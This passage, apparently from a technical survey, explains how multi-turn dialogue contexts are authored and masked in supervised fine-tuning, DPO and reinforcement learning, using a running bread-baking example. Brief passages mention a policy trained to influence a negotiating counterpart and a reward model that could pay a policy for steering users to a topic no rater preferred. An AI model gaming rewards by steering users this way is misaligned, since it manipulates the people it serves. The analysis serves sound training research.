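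After automatic pruning, 52,600 dialogues remained, 42 percent of them with five or more turns. Annotators then rated single turns and whole conversations, producing 32,459 sets of preferences, and their choices determined which branches to keep. People therefore influenced the contexts by choosing among them after the follow-up questions had been generated. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, a worker chose a1 and then wrote u2 in response.

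Chen and colleagues found that preferences about single turns were more useful for modelling what people value than preferences about whole conversations. Other models were poor substitutes for the human annotators, agreeing with them about 60 percent of the time on single turns and much less often on whole conversations.

In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) generated text conversations in two ways to train Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar pair of methods for the model's own preference data, in which the chosen and rejected versions of each conversation differ only in the last turn.

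One method is self-talk, in which a language model plays the user and reads each assistant reply before writing the next message. The simulated user might change its instructions, ask for clarification or build on something the assistant just introduced. In the bread dialogue, it could respond to the advice about longer rises by asking whether the dough could rise in the fridge.

The other method, TurnWiseData, starts with the final user message. Graf and colleagues took a real user's question from WildChat and had GPT-4.1 write other messages that the same user might have sent earlier, either paraphrases of the question or related questions. They placed these messages before the original one, giving conversations with two to eight user turns. For example, if the original question is why sourdough comes out dense, the earlier questions might be which flour suits a beginner and how to keep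 a starter alive in winter.

GPT-4.1 wrote each of these messages independently, so none of them responds to an assistant turn. The assistant turns between them fit the definition of back-filled turns, but they rarely have the mismatch that can occur in HelpSteer's contexts, because each message makes sense alone. However, the data contains no real follow-ups, such as "No, I'm a beginner," so the policy isn't trained to handle a user who objects to what it has just written.

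If a preference dataset already has two replies to the original question, putting that question last lets a developer keep the replies and add a history in front of the question. The replies would then be older than the history they seem to continue.

Graf and colleagues used two combinations of models to write their preference pairs. In one, GPT-4.1 wrote the chosen reply and GPT-3.5 Turbo the rejected one. In the other, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen reply and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. They don't specify which model wrote the assistant turns before the final reply. In their supervised fine-tuning data, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B wrote the assistant turns.

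### What the extra turns add

To measure the effect, Graf and colleagues had a model answer the same question twice, once given the question alone and once at the end of a longer conversation. GPT-4.1 then judged the two answers against each other. A score below 50 percent means that the model answers worse in conversation than when given the question alone. A second score is based on comparing the answer given in conversation with GPT-4's answer to the question alone.

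These are the results for DPO training, where "mix" means that the added conversations came from both methods.

| Preference data | Wins against its own single-turn answer | Wins against GPT-4's single-turn answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3's single-turn data | 35.0% | 37.4% |
| Plus 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations | 41.2% | 39.1% |
| Plus 10,000 conversations, mix | 40.9% | 38.7% |
| Plus the same 10,000, cut to one user turn | 38.9% | 38.6% |
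| Plus 20,000 conversations, mix | 44.2% | 43.4% |

The best DPO run raised the first score by 9.2 points, although the model still answered better without a conversation. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations raised the same score by 12.8 points, from 30.1 to 42.9. But it lowered the model's scores for following precise instructions (from 81.3 to 76.7 on IFEval) and general knowledge (from 66.7 to 61.4 on MMLU), both of which DPO left nearly unchanged.

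The row with the shortened conversations is the best evidence on the role of context. Cutting the 10,000 conversations to a single user turn removes every earlier assistant turn but keeps 3.9 of the 5.9 points gained on the first score. With supervised fine-tuning, the shortened data keeps 10.1 of 11.8 points. Graf and colleagues correctly conclude that extra chat data can't account for the whole improvement, but it accounts for most of it in these runs. They didn't run the same check on the 20,000 conversations, and each figure comes from a single run.

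They also tested whether it mattered which model had written the earlier assistant turns in the test itself. Replacing GPT-4's turns with GPT-3.5 Turbo's changed the scores by about two points at most and left the ranking of the models broadly unchanged. This may not count against LMArena's reading of the Gemini results, because Graf and colleagues designed their questions so that a model could answer each one without the earlier turns, whereas an Arena user often asks about the reply she has just chosen.

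He and colleagues found a smaller benefit from multi-turn contexts. They trained Tülu 3 8B, another Allen Institute model, with DPO on pairs built from either single-turn or multi-turn ShareGPT prompts. Multi-turn contexts raised scores by 0.7 on the second turn of MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up, but did not improve scores on single-turn tests. The researchers call the gain marginal but point out that most benchmarks barely test long conversations.

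A sample prompt printed in *AIR* casts some doubt on this comparison. The user asks three questions about marketing programmes, and both earlier assistant turns are the same remark about cooking with lemon juice. The remark is almost identical to a line in the sample conversation that the company Mistral uses to illustrate its chat format, so formatting code may have inserted it in place of ChatGPT's answers. This may be a mistake in one illustration. If it affected the training prompts generally, the "multi-turn" examples contained the user's earlier questions but no real answers, and the experiment didn't measure the effect of including real assistant turns.

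### One example, three authors

Pairing a strong model's replies with a weak one's, as Graf and colleagues did, has become a common way to make preference data without human raters. The idea is that the gap between two replies can make a pair useful even if neither is worth imitating. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, further supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's output worsened the model, but DPO on pairs with Qwen3 32B's reply chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's improved it. The Olmo 3 team built those pairs from 200,000 prompts, including 40,701 from WildChat. Graf and colleagues describe the pool that supplied most of these prompts as primarily single-turn, so probably only a minority include earlier turns.

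Suppose our baker typed her questions into WildChat's free chatbot in the summer of 2024, and a developer now uses the conversation up to u3 as a context for DPO.

| Text | Author | What the author had read |
|---|---|---|
| u1, u2, u3 | The baker | GPT-4o's replies so far |
| a1, a2 | GPT-4o | The conversation so far |
| Chosen reply, with the timetable | Qwen3 32B | The whole context |
| Rejected reply, repeating the advice about longer rises | Qwen3 0.6B | The whole context |

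Three models other than the policy wrote the assistant's text. The policy learns what to do after GPT-4o's question about rising times, whether or not it would have asked that question itself.

For OpenAI, though, GPT-4o would count as an earlier version, and the same goes for Google and the Gemini replies in the Arena data.

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to every turn. EngGPT2 is an Italian-English model from the Italian company Engineering Group, and its preference data reuses the conversations from its supervised fine-tuning. After each conversation is split by turn, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B each write a new candidate for every assistant message, presumably with the larger model's reply as the chosen one. The preference data therefore omits the original last message of each conversation but keeps the earlier ones as context for later examples.

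Large models from other developers, chiefly Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, generated a substantial part of the fine-tuning corpus. So Qwen3-32B probably generated both the earlier assistant turns and the chosen reply in some examples.

EngGPT2 had also trained on these conversations before the preference stage began, so although it didn't write them, they may have been closer to its own style than a random WildChat log would be. The preference stage raised its score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, from 53 to 70, but that result doesn't separate the effect of the multi-turn contexts from that of the single-turn examples.

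### Fresh replies to an old conversation

A developer can also have the policy write candidate replies. He and colleagues sampled four replies to each prompt from the Tülu model they were about to train and four from other models. Pairs with one reply from the policy and one from another model worked best, beating pairs from other models alone by 1.38 points on average and pairs from the policy alone by 2.56.

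All of these replies answered the same stored prompts, as the policy's replies did in Llama 2's PPO stage. In the bread example, the developer could replace both Qwen replies with samples from the policy, and the prompt would still contain GPT-4o's a1 and a2. The timetable the policy writes can't change what the baker asks next, because her conversation ended in 2024.

Even if the policy also rewrote a1 and a2, the context wouldn't be self-generated, because those turns would be back-filled and the baker's messages wouldn't change. In self-talk, the user's messages do respond to the assistant's turns. But if an earlier checkpoint generates those conversations and the developer saves them before training, the contexts are still logged, with between-round influence.

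## Which turns carry the training loss

Whether a model learns to write turns like a1 and a2 depends on the loss mask, so knowing who wrote them isn't enough to tell. A developer can train a model on replies that another company's model wrote, and can leave the model's own replies out of the loss.

### One conversation under four rules

Suppose the bread dialogue ends with a3, the reply containing the timetable. Give the user's three messages invented lengths of 40, 20 and 30 tokens, and the assistant's replies 100, 140 and 170. The conversation then has 500 tokens, 410 of them the assistant's, leaving aside the markers that separate messages. The loss in supervised fine-tuning is

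L = −Σ m_j log p(x_j | x_1, …, x_{j−1}),

where x_j is the j-th token, and the mask m_j is 1 if that token counts and 0 if it doesn't.

| Rule | Turns that count | Tokens in the loss | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | Everything, including the user's messages | 500 | 500 |
| All assistant turns | a1, a2, a3 | 410 | 500 |
| Last assistant turn only | a3 | 170 | 500 |
| Turn-level split | a1, a2 and a3, each in its own example | 410 | 940 |

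The split produces examples of 140, 300 and 500 tokens, because each one repeats the conversation so far. Their total loss is the same as when all assistant turns are counted in one pass. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so a2 has the same probability whether or not u3 and a3 follow. *One-Pass to Reason* (Goru, Mehta and Jain, 2025) describes the single pass as a key optimisation for ordinary chat data.

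The way the loss is averaged can break this equivalence. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes two stages of fine-tuning. The first averages the loss over all output tokens in a batch, and the second averages it within each conversation so that long outputs don't dominate. With the second method, a1 has 24 percent of the conversation's weight if the bread conversation is one example. If a developer splits the conversation and averages each example separately, a1 has a third of the weight, and the conversation counts three times as much as a single question and answer.

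Masked turns stay in the input. Sebastian Raschka, who writes machine learning textbooks, explains that gradients from the loss on the third assistant turn still flow back through the model's internal representations of the first two.

*ACC* (2026) argues that this indirect signal is weak for agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The usual mask excludes tool results from the loss, and the gradient from the final answer must reach them through a long chain of intermediate turns. This may overstate the problem, since attention also connects the final answer directly to every earlier token.

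Counting the user's messages toward the loss has a more obvious drawback, since the model learns to write them. *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, a post for alignment researchers, calls this the most common mistake its author sees. It mentions a 2021 customer-service model that made a sexual comment during a demonstration to a potential customer. The developer eventually found that a user had once said the same thing to the model. Replying to a comment, the author was less worried about ordinary commercial training and expected strange effects there to be uncommon.

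If the loss is unmasked, a long prompt can also outweigh a short answer. In Raschka's example, a record has a 1,000-token prompt and a 50-token answer, so about 95 percent of the loss comes from the prompt.

### What the toolkits count by default

Many developers use a toolkit instead of writing their own loss mask, so the toolkit's defaults determine which turns carry the loss unless someone changes them. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documents the defaults of TRL, a popular open library for post-training. *Chat Template Description* covers the settings that XTuner, another open toolkit, uses for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. *thinking history* describes the recipes of Fireworks AI, a company that fine-tunes and hosts open models.

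| Toolkit | Setting or data format | Turns that count | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | List of messages, default settings | Everything | 500 |
| TRL | List of messages, `assistant_only_loss` on | a1, a2, a3 | 410 |
| TRL | First five messages as the prompt, a3 as the completion | a3 | 170 |
| XTuner for GPT-OSS | Default | a3 | 170 |
| XTuner for GPT-OSS | `only_last_assistant_loss` off | a1, a2, a3 | 410 |
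| Fireworks AI | Default | a1, a2, a3 | 410 |

In TRL, the file format can determine whether a1 and a2 carry loss, even if the developer never thought about it. TRL trains on 500 tokens of a conversation stored as a list of messages, but on 170 if the same conversation is stored as a prompt with a completion. By default, TRL treats a list of messages in the way the post warns against.

TRL cuts sequences to 1,024 tokens by default and keeps the beginning. If only the last reply counts toward the loss and the conversation is long, this removes the tokens that should carry the loss. Raschka warns that an example with no target tokens can leave the average loss undefined in some implementations.

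Recent projects also differ. *Motif 3* (2026), the report on a current language model, describes including all assistant responses in the loss, both for next-token prediction and for an additional objective that predicts several tokens ahead. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between characters with written biographies, includes only the final turn in the loss and uses the biographies and earlier dialogue as context.

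### Reasoning models and deleted thinking

Reasoning models write out their thinking before each reply. Many chat formats delete that thinking once the user sends another message, so when the model writes a2, it can read a1 but not the thinking that led to it.

This makes it hard to train every turn in one pass. If the developer keeps all the thinking, a2 trains with a1's thinking in its context, which won't be there in use. If the developer deletes the earlier thinking, a1 trains without the thinking that produced it, which teaches the model to answer straight away.

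By default, XTuner avoids both problems by deleting the thinking from the earlier assistant turns, a1 and a2, and computing the loss only on the last assistant message. If a developer turns the loss back on for every turn, the model trains on a1 and a2 without their thinking.

TRL has a less visible version of the same problem. The original format for Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, drops thinking from before the last user query. According to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, turning on `assistant_only_loss` for Qwen3 replaces this format with a modified one that always keeps the thinking. The setting therefore changes the context as well as the loss.

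Splitting conversations by turn solves the problem but requires more processing. Mellum 2, a model from the software company JetBrains, has two variants trained on the same data mix. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the variant without thinking trains on every assistant turn in a single example. The thinking variant trains only on the last turn of each example, and the developers make up to five examples from each conversation, each ending at a different turn.

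Goru and colleagues found a way to do it in one pass by including every reply twice. Hiding the first turn's thinking from later turns isn't enough, because the model's internal representation of the first reply, a1, already contains information from that thinking.

- One copy comes after the thinking, can attend to it, and carries loss.
- The other copy can't attend to the thinking and carries no loss. Later turns read this one.

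A custom attention mask enforces these rules. The position numbers also need adjusting so that u2 appears to directly follow a1, with no gap where the thinking was. The thinking carries loss, but the user's messages don't.

Goru and colleagues prove that a single pass gives the same loss as separate passes, while its processing time grows with the square of the number of turns instead of the cube. The benefit is small for short conversations. With 300 tokens of thinking before each reply, three separate passes over the bread dialogue process 1,840 tokens, and the single pass processes 1,810. With ten turns of the same average size, separate passes would process about 12,200 tokens and the single pass about 6,000.

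*ClueFlow* (2026) deals with a related problem in search agents, whose visible context changes as they work. It gives each selected reply its own training example, with the exact input the agent had when it wrote the reply. Other replies share longer examples. When a selected reply appears as history in a shared example, *ClueFlow* masks its loss there, so it serves only as context.

Some newer models avoid the difficulty by keeping the thinking from earlier turns. Fireworks AI lists Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 as keeping it across user turns by default, and Kimi K2.7 Code as always keeping it. DeepSeek V4 keeps it when a conversation declares tools and drops it otherwise. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping earlier thinking raised reasoning models' scores by about 2 to 5 percent on a multi-turn test of tool use.

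If a model keeps its earlier thinking, though, who wrote a1 matters more. A log of someone else's chatbot often contains only the visible replies. The format for Qwen 3.6 can insert an empty thinking section when an earlier message has no thinking. A policy trained on GPT-4o's a1 and a2 would then have two empty thinking sections in its context during training, but its own thinking in use.

### Earlier turns that Meta left out of the loss

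Developers may also mask earlier assistant turns because they are bad examples to train on. Early RLHF versions of Llama 2 tended to stop following a standing instruction, such as to act as a public figure, after a few turns. Meta developed a method called Ghost Attention to fix this.

1. Take an existing dialogue and attach an instruction, such as "answer in French", to every user message.
2. Have the latest chat model write a reply.
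3. Delete the instruction from all user messages except the first.
4. Fine-tune on the result with the loss set to zero on all previous turns, assistant messages included.

Meta says it masks the earlier assistant messages because they don't match the new reply. Most likely, a1 and a2 came from the original dialogue and are in English, while the new a3 is in French. If all three carried loss, 240 of the 410 trained tokens would teach the model to ignore the instruction. With the mask, the model learns only to follow an instruction from the first message, even after two replies that didn't follow it.

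Meta applied Ghost Attention after the third RLHF version and found that the model followed such instructions for more than 20 turns. The model also followed an instruction that wasn't in the training data, to always answer in haiku. Meta doesn't say who wrote the original dialogues, but the training put no loss on their assistant turns, so it did not teach the model to imitate them.

For Llama 3's supervised fine-tuning, Meta masked the prompt and computed the loss only on the target tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an average of 846.1 tokens per example, of which 535.7 are context. If the mask covered the whole context, as the description suggests, about 63 percent of the fine-tuning tokens did not contribute to the loss. That share is 67 percent for general English, 50 percent for code, 42 percent for exam-like questions and 98 percent for the small set of long-context examples.

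Earlier Llama models probably wrote much of this masked text. In Meta's preference data, the average reply has 284 tokens and the average prompt has 44.5, so assistant replies make up most of the text in an ordinary conversation.

Many of these replies may never have been fine-tuning targets, because Meta used new samples from its latest model instead. In the earlier Llama 3 example, P's a1 stayed in the contexts of the later examples, so the next model had to continue from it, but a1 was not itself a target. It could still carry loss in DPO, as the chosen reply to u1.

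### Why a shared context cancels in DPO

DPO compares the policy with a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before DPO began. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives the loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived. For one preference pair, it is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)) − log(π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x))]).

Here y_c is the chosen reply, y_r is the rejected one, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the preference signal. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

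Suppose a developer forgets to mask the context and uses the probability of the whole conversation. Since log π(x, y) = log π(x) + log π(y | x), the policy's part of the formula becomes

[log π(x) + log π(y_c | x)] − [log π(x) + log π(y_r | x)] = log π(y_c | x) − log π(y_r | x).

The term log π(x), which includes the probabilities of a1 and a2, cancels, as does the same term for the reference model. The 330 tokens of context in the bread example therefore add nothing to the loss as targets, whether or not they are masked and whoever wrote them. If GPT-4o wrote a1 and a2, DPO trains the policy to prefer one continuation of those turns over another, but doesn't directly train it to write them.

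Tokens that the two *replies* share don't cancel in this way, because they follow different text. In Llama 3's DPO stage, Meta masked markers such as the one that ends a reply. With the markers in the loss, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of a reply or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that the loss pushed the probability of the same marker up in the chosen reply and down in the rejected one. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes a similar mask for end markers.

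### When the context doesn't cancel

Some DPO variants divide each log-probability by the length of the text. If the context is unmasked, its log-probability then no longer cancels between the chosen and rejected replies. Suppose the context x has 330 tokens and log π(x) = −300, while the chosen reply has 170 tokens and the rejected one has 100. The context adds −300/500 = −0.60 to the chosen side and −300/430 = −0.70 to the rejected side. Masking the context prevents this, as does using a plain sum over the reply's tokens. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using such a sum for a family of Japanese models.

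Pairs that diverge before the final reply are a bigger exception. If a developer gives TRL two complete conversations, a function described in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* uses the longest run of identical opening messages as the prompt and everything after it as the completion. If the bread conversations differ only in a3, the prompt contains the first five messages. If they differ from a1 onward, the prompt is just u1, and the chosen completion has 460 tokens, including 50 from the user's messages.

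The original Chatbot Arena records can have this form too, with the same u2 after two different first replies. The loss then includes

log π(u2 | u1, a1) − log π(u2 | u1, a1′).

Unless the developer masks user messages, DPO trains the policy to assign the user's second message a higher probability after the preferred first reply than after the rejected one. That might be useful for a user simulator, but it isn't what someone training an assistant usually wants.

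Adding an ordinary likelihood term can also bring the context back into the loss. DPO can lower the probability of the chosen reply as long as the rejected reply's probability falls further. To prevent this, Meta trained Llama 3 with an added term that raises the likelihood of the chosen sequence, with a weight of 0.2. TeleChat2 used the same weight.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), on a model trained to evaluate other models' answers, writes the combined loss so that the added term covers only the chosen output, given the prompt. For the bread example, this is

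L_DPO − α log π(a3 | x),

with α as the weight, which counts 170 tokens. If the term covered the whole sequence instead, it would also include −α log π(x), and nothing on the rejected side would cancel it. All 500 tokens would then carry loss, including a1, a2 and the user's messages. Meta applied its term to "the chosen sequences" and doesn't specify whether it masked the context. It did mask prompts in supervised fine-tuning, so it probably did so here as well.

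### A reward model scores the end

A reward model takes the whole context as input but scores only the final reply, so it isn't trained to predict the tokens in either.

Who wrote a1 can still affect the result. If a1 contains an error, a reply that corrects it should score higher than one that repeats it, and the reward model can only learn this by using a1.

For Llama 3, Meta put the context in a single row, followed by the two or three candidate replies in random order, instead of repeating the context for each reply. Meta describes this as an approximation that made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

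A reward model could add 5 points to every reply about bread and none to replies about tax without changing its training loss, because anything that depends only on the context cancels.

### One reply or a whole episode

In standard RLHF on the bread example, the policy writes a new a3 after the logged a1 and a2, and only a3 carries loss. If the new a3 also has 170 tokens, training adjusts the probabilities of those 170 and uses the other 330 only as context, even if an earlier version of the policy wrote a1 and a2.

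In a whole episode, the policy writes a1, reads the user's response, writes a2, and continues to the end. The probability of the episode after u1 is a product of the policy's choices and the user's responses:

P(episode) = π(a1 | x1) · P(u2 | x1, a1) · π(a2 | x2) · P(u3 | x2, a2) · π(a3 | x3),

where x1, x2 and x3 are the contexts before each reply. Changing the policy's weights changes only the three π terms. The user's messages come from a person or a separate simulator, so their probabilities have no gradient with respect to the policy. The basic update is therefore

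Σ_k A_k ∇ log π(a_k | x_k),

where A_k measures how much better than expected things went after reply k. All 410 assistant tokens carry loss, and the mask covers the user's 90. The same reasoning applies to search results and other text from tools.

In supervised fine-tuning, masking the user's turns is a design choice, because a developer could sensibly train a model to write both roles. In reinforcement learning, masking follows from the mathematics, because including the user's tokens would give the policy credit or blame for text it didn't generate.

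However, you can't tell from the mask who wrote the turns. *KnowCoder-A1* (2025), a paper on an agent that answers questions using a knowledge base, describes supervised fine-tuning on complete expert trajectories. The loss covers every thought and action and leaves out the tools' results, as it would in a reinforcement learning episode. But the model being trained did not write those trajectories in that run. Conversely, a developer could let the policy hold a whole conversation and then train only its last reply. Neither a1 nor a2 would carry loss, even though the policy wrote both during the run.

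Whole episodes also need consistent formatting. When training a tool-using model with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, Hugging Face's TRL library requires that adding a tool's result leave the text of earlier messages unchanged. If the format deleted or rewrote earlier thinking, the training text would not match the model's input when it chose its next action.

A reward model trained on pairs with shared contexts can cause another problem here. The 5 extra points for bread do no harm after a logged context, because every candidate reply gets them. But in an episode, the policy's own a1 can influence whether the conversation stays on bread. If the developer credits a1 with the total score of later turns, the policy can gain those points by keeping the user on the subject, though no rater expressed a preference for that.

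## Training in which the model writes its own earlier turns

For a policy to write a1, read a reply and then write a2 during training, a person or program has to act as the user. Real users are rarely available during a training run, so developers usually use a user simulator or, for technical tasks, a tool that returns search results or checks an answer.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the bread dialogue and has a second language model, the simulator, play the baker. The simulator gets instructions that the policy can't see: the loaf comes out dense, the dough rises for four hours in a cold kitchen, and the bread has to go into the oven at seven.

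1. The policy reads u1, the complaint about the loaf, and writes a1.
2. The simulator reads a1 and writes u2. If a1 asks about rising time, u2 gives it. If a1 recommends another flour, u2 may be a question about flour.
3. The policy writes a2, the simulator writes u3, and they go on until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach a limit.
4. A scoring program or reward model grades the result, for instance with 1 if the final timetable works and 0 if it doesn't.
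5. The developer runs several conversations from the same u1 and updates the policy on its own turns, leaving out the simulator's.
6. The updated policy starts the next set of conversations.

Several of the methods below use GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each conversation's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of four conversations succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every policy turn in a successful conversation gets +1, and every policy turn in a failed one gets −1. Even a poor a1 gets +1 if a later turn leads the conversation to succeed.

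A policy can also receive credit for later turns without writing the whole context. It could continue a logged conversation with the simulator, and its first new reply would receive credit based on how the conversation ends.

### From Sparrow to CollabLLM

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes an early form of self-play in which people chose among the model's messages. The model was Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web. DeepMind started with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and a hand-written prompt that demonstrated good dialogue. Raters saw an unfinished conversation and several candidates for the next message, and the one they picked became part of the conversation. This was much like HH-RLHF, except that the model also wrote candidates for the *user's* messages, and raters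 chose among those too. In the bread dialogue, the model would have written both the question about rising time and the answer "four hours, in a cold kitchen", and a person would have chosen each message.

In a second task, people wrote the user's messages and tried to make the model break a particular rule, such as one against offering financial advice. DeepMind trained reward models on both kinds of judgement, used them to train the policy, and collected more dialogues with the improved policy. Dialogues from one round therefore affected the policy used in the next.

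Self-play can also happen during a training run. A developer can add each new reply to a stored dialogue and later sample the longer dialogue as a context.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* compares finished conversations instead of single messages. In its main test environment, built by prompting Google's Gemini, a teacher guides a student through a random topic. Written principles of effective learning determine which of two complete conversations is better. To train a single reply, the method estimates how likely the resulting conversation is to beat one held by a rival policy. The rival starts from the opening message, even if the reply comes halfway through, because a good reply should lead to a better conversation than any the student could have had instead. The method clearly beat those that handled each turn separately.

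Another experiment trained a car dealer to get the highest price, so the policy earned its reward precisely by influencing the other party.

REFUEL, which Gao and colleagues introduced later in 2024, derives a training signal for one reply from the scores of whole conversations. From a context s, the policy writes two replies, y and y′, and continues both conversations to the end. The difference between the two final scores estimates how much better y is than y′ for everything that follows. The policy then learns by minimising

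( (1/η) [ log(π(y | s) / π_t(y | s)) − log(π(y′ | s) / π_t(y′ | s)) ] − [ r(end) − r(end′) ] )²,

where π_t is the policy before the update, r is the score of a finished conversation, and η controls the size of the step. Suppose one version of a2 asks when the bread has to be ready and leads to a score of 0.9, while another repeats general advice and leads to 0.4. With η = 1, the target is to raise the probability of the first reply relative to the second by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65.

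CollabLLM, published by Shirley Wu and colleagues in 2025, also takes later turns into account when scoring replies. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang and colleagues describe CollabLLM as learning from online conversations with a prompted simulator when they discuss earlier research, but they treat it as DPO on fixed logs in their experiments. These descriptions are compatible if a developer generates conversations with a simulator, saves them as logged contexts and then runs DPO.

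### Changing the context and the credit separately

Gao and colleagues compared all four combinations of context and credit by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with each. Conversations lasted up to five turns, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 playing the user. In 500 test conversations, GPT-4 compared each trained model's replies with those of the same model before this training. The table gives average win rates for REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends, and for REFUEL, which is in the bottom right cell.

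| Context before the trained reply | Credit for that reply alone | Credit for the rest of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Written by the policy during training | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each change adds about 2.5 points. The left column is the cleaner test of authorship because both of its methods train only the last reply. Methods in the right column train replies at any point in the conversation, so the columns differ in more than credit.

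With training on only the last reply, switching to self-generated contexts also improved two other algorithms, DPO by 2.0 points and RLOO (another reinforcement learning method) by 3.7. For REBEL, self-generated contexts lowered the win rate on the first turn from 60.0 to 55.2 percent but raised it on the fifth from 48.4 to 57.8. Training a policy on its own earlier turns should produce roughly this pattern, since the first reply has no earlier turns to build on. With 500 conversations, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the fifth-turn gap is more convincing than most of the others.

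Gao and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they write that self-generated contexts consistently did better. RLOO reached 50.2 percent with logged contexts and credit for later turns, but only 48.0 percent with self-generated contexts and without that credit. REFUEL's policy beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama on the fourth and fifth turns, but the larger model did better on average, at 61.2 percent.

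The same simulator played the user in training and in testing, so policies trained on self-generated contexts had practised with the test simulator as well as with their own turns. A second experiment avoids this confound by taking every user question from existing dialogues and having the policy back-fill a1 and a2. With REBEL, replacing the logged assistant turns with the policy's own raised the win rate from 70.4 to 73.4 percent on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 79.6 to 80.2 percent on HH-RLHF. A policy's own turns may therefore help slightly even when the user can't react to them, although the HH-RLHF gain could easily be due to chance.

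### How recently the policy wrote its context

Models often do worse when a user reveals a problem piece by piece. They answer too early, and their wrong guess stays in the context. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen models on such conversations. They cut maths and programming problems into as many as five pieces and showed one per turn. The current policy replied to each piece, so it had also written the earlier assistant turns in its context. At the end, it earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer or, if the researchers had held back some of the pieces, for writing "Abstain" instead. Training began with whole problems and split them into more pieces as the policy's average reward reached a threshold.

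The main measure is accuracy on problems given in pieces, divided by accuracy on the same problems given all at once. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 62.6 to 75.1 percent. Self-written contexts seem to explain only part of such gains. In a smaller model, multi-turn training without the abstention reward raised the measure from 58.8 to 64.3 percent, and rewarding abstention in a tenth of the conversations raised it to 71.9 percent. Rewarding abstention in half of the conversations lowered the measure to 27.4 percent because the model abstained far too often.

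Fine-tuning the larger model on output from Gemini 2.5 Pro left its score almost unchanged, at 62.7 percent. But in that comparison, the learning method and the reward differ as well as the author of the training text. And in Li and colleagues' training, the pieces arrived in a fixed order whatever the policy wrote, so the policy could keep bad guesses out of its own turns but couldn't influence the user's.

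A reliable simulator is hard to build for many tasks. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, do without one during training and refresh the contexts in batches. They deploy a policy, log complete conversations and their outcomes, train the next policy on the logs, and deploy that one. Each logged reply gets a return,

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …,

where γ makes later rewards count for less. If the baker's loaf succeeds after a3 and γ is 0.9, then a3 gets 1, a2 gets 0.9 and a1 gets 0.81. A second model learns to predict these returns from a context and a reply. The policy then writes new replies to the logged contexts, and the predicted return serves as the reward in ordinary single-turn GRPO.

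Training can reward a reply for what it leads the user to do, even though these contexts are logged and each version influences the next from round to round. If offers of a timetable tended to come before successful loaves, the prediction model would score such offers highly, and the policy would learn to make them without interacting with a user during the update. Logged contexts therefore don't guarantee one-step scoring, which also requires a reward that ignores what happens after the reply.

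Jiang and colleagues prove that if the new policy's replies have at least as high an expected return as the old policy's in every context, its whole conversations will be at least as good. The proof assumes accurate predictions. If the deployed policy nearly always gives the same kind of reply, the logs contain little evidence about alternatives, so the researchers suggest deliberately varying tone, length and emoji use. They report that the method beat single-turn and multi-turn baselines in six negotiation environments, but language models played both sides.

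Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, sample the conversations only once, from the model as it was before training. The model tries a problem, and whenever its answer is wrong it receives the same message, "Incorrect. Please think again." It gets up to five attempts. DRIFT then gives each conversation τ a weight,

w(τ) = exp(R(τ)/β) / Z,

and fine-tunes the policy on the final replies in proportion to these weights. R is higher for early success and lower for repeated answers, β controls how strongly the weights favour good conversations, and Z is the average of the exponentials for the same problem. With β = 0.1, suppose that three conversations have returns of 1, 0.9 and 0. Their weights are about 2.19, 0.81 and 0.0001, so the failed conversation hardly counts.

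Earlier attempts stay in the context but are excluded from the loss. In a successful conversation they are all wrong answers, and Mu and colleagues got better results when they didn't train the policy to reproduce them.

Mu and colleagues compared DRIFT with UFO, a reinforcement learning method that keeps generating new conversations during training. Averaged over six benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 46.4 percent of problems within five attempts before training, 60.5 percent after DRIFT and 60.2 percent after UFO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 48.1 percent before training, 55.6 percent after DRIFT and 56.1 percent after UFO. On this task, continually generating new conversations seems to have helped very little.

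That evidence is narrow, because the "user" only repeats one sentence and each answer is plainly right or wrong. DRIFT also can't reinforce a strategy that never appears in its original samples. Mu and colleagues saw a modest further gain when they generated new conversations partway through training.

### When training reads a different history

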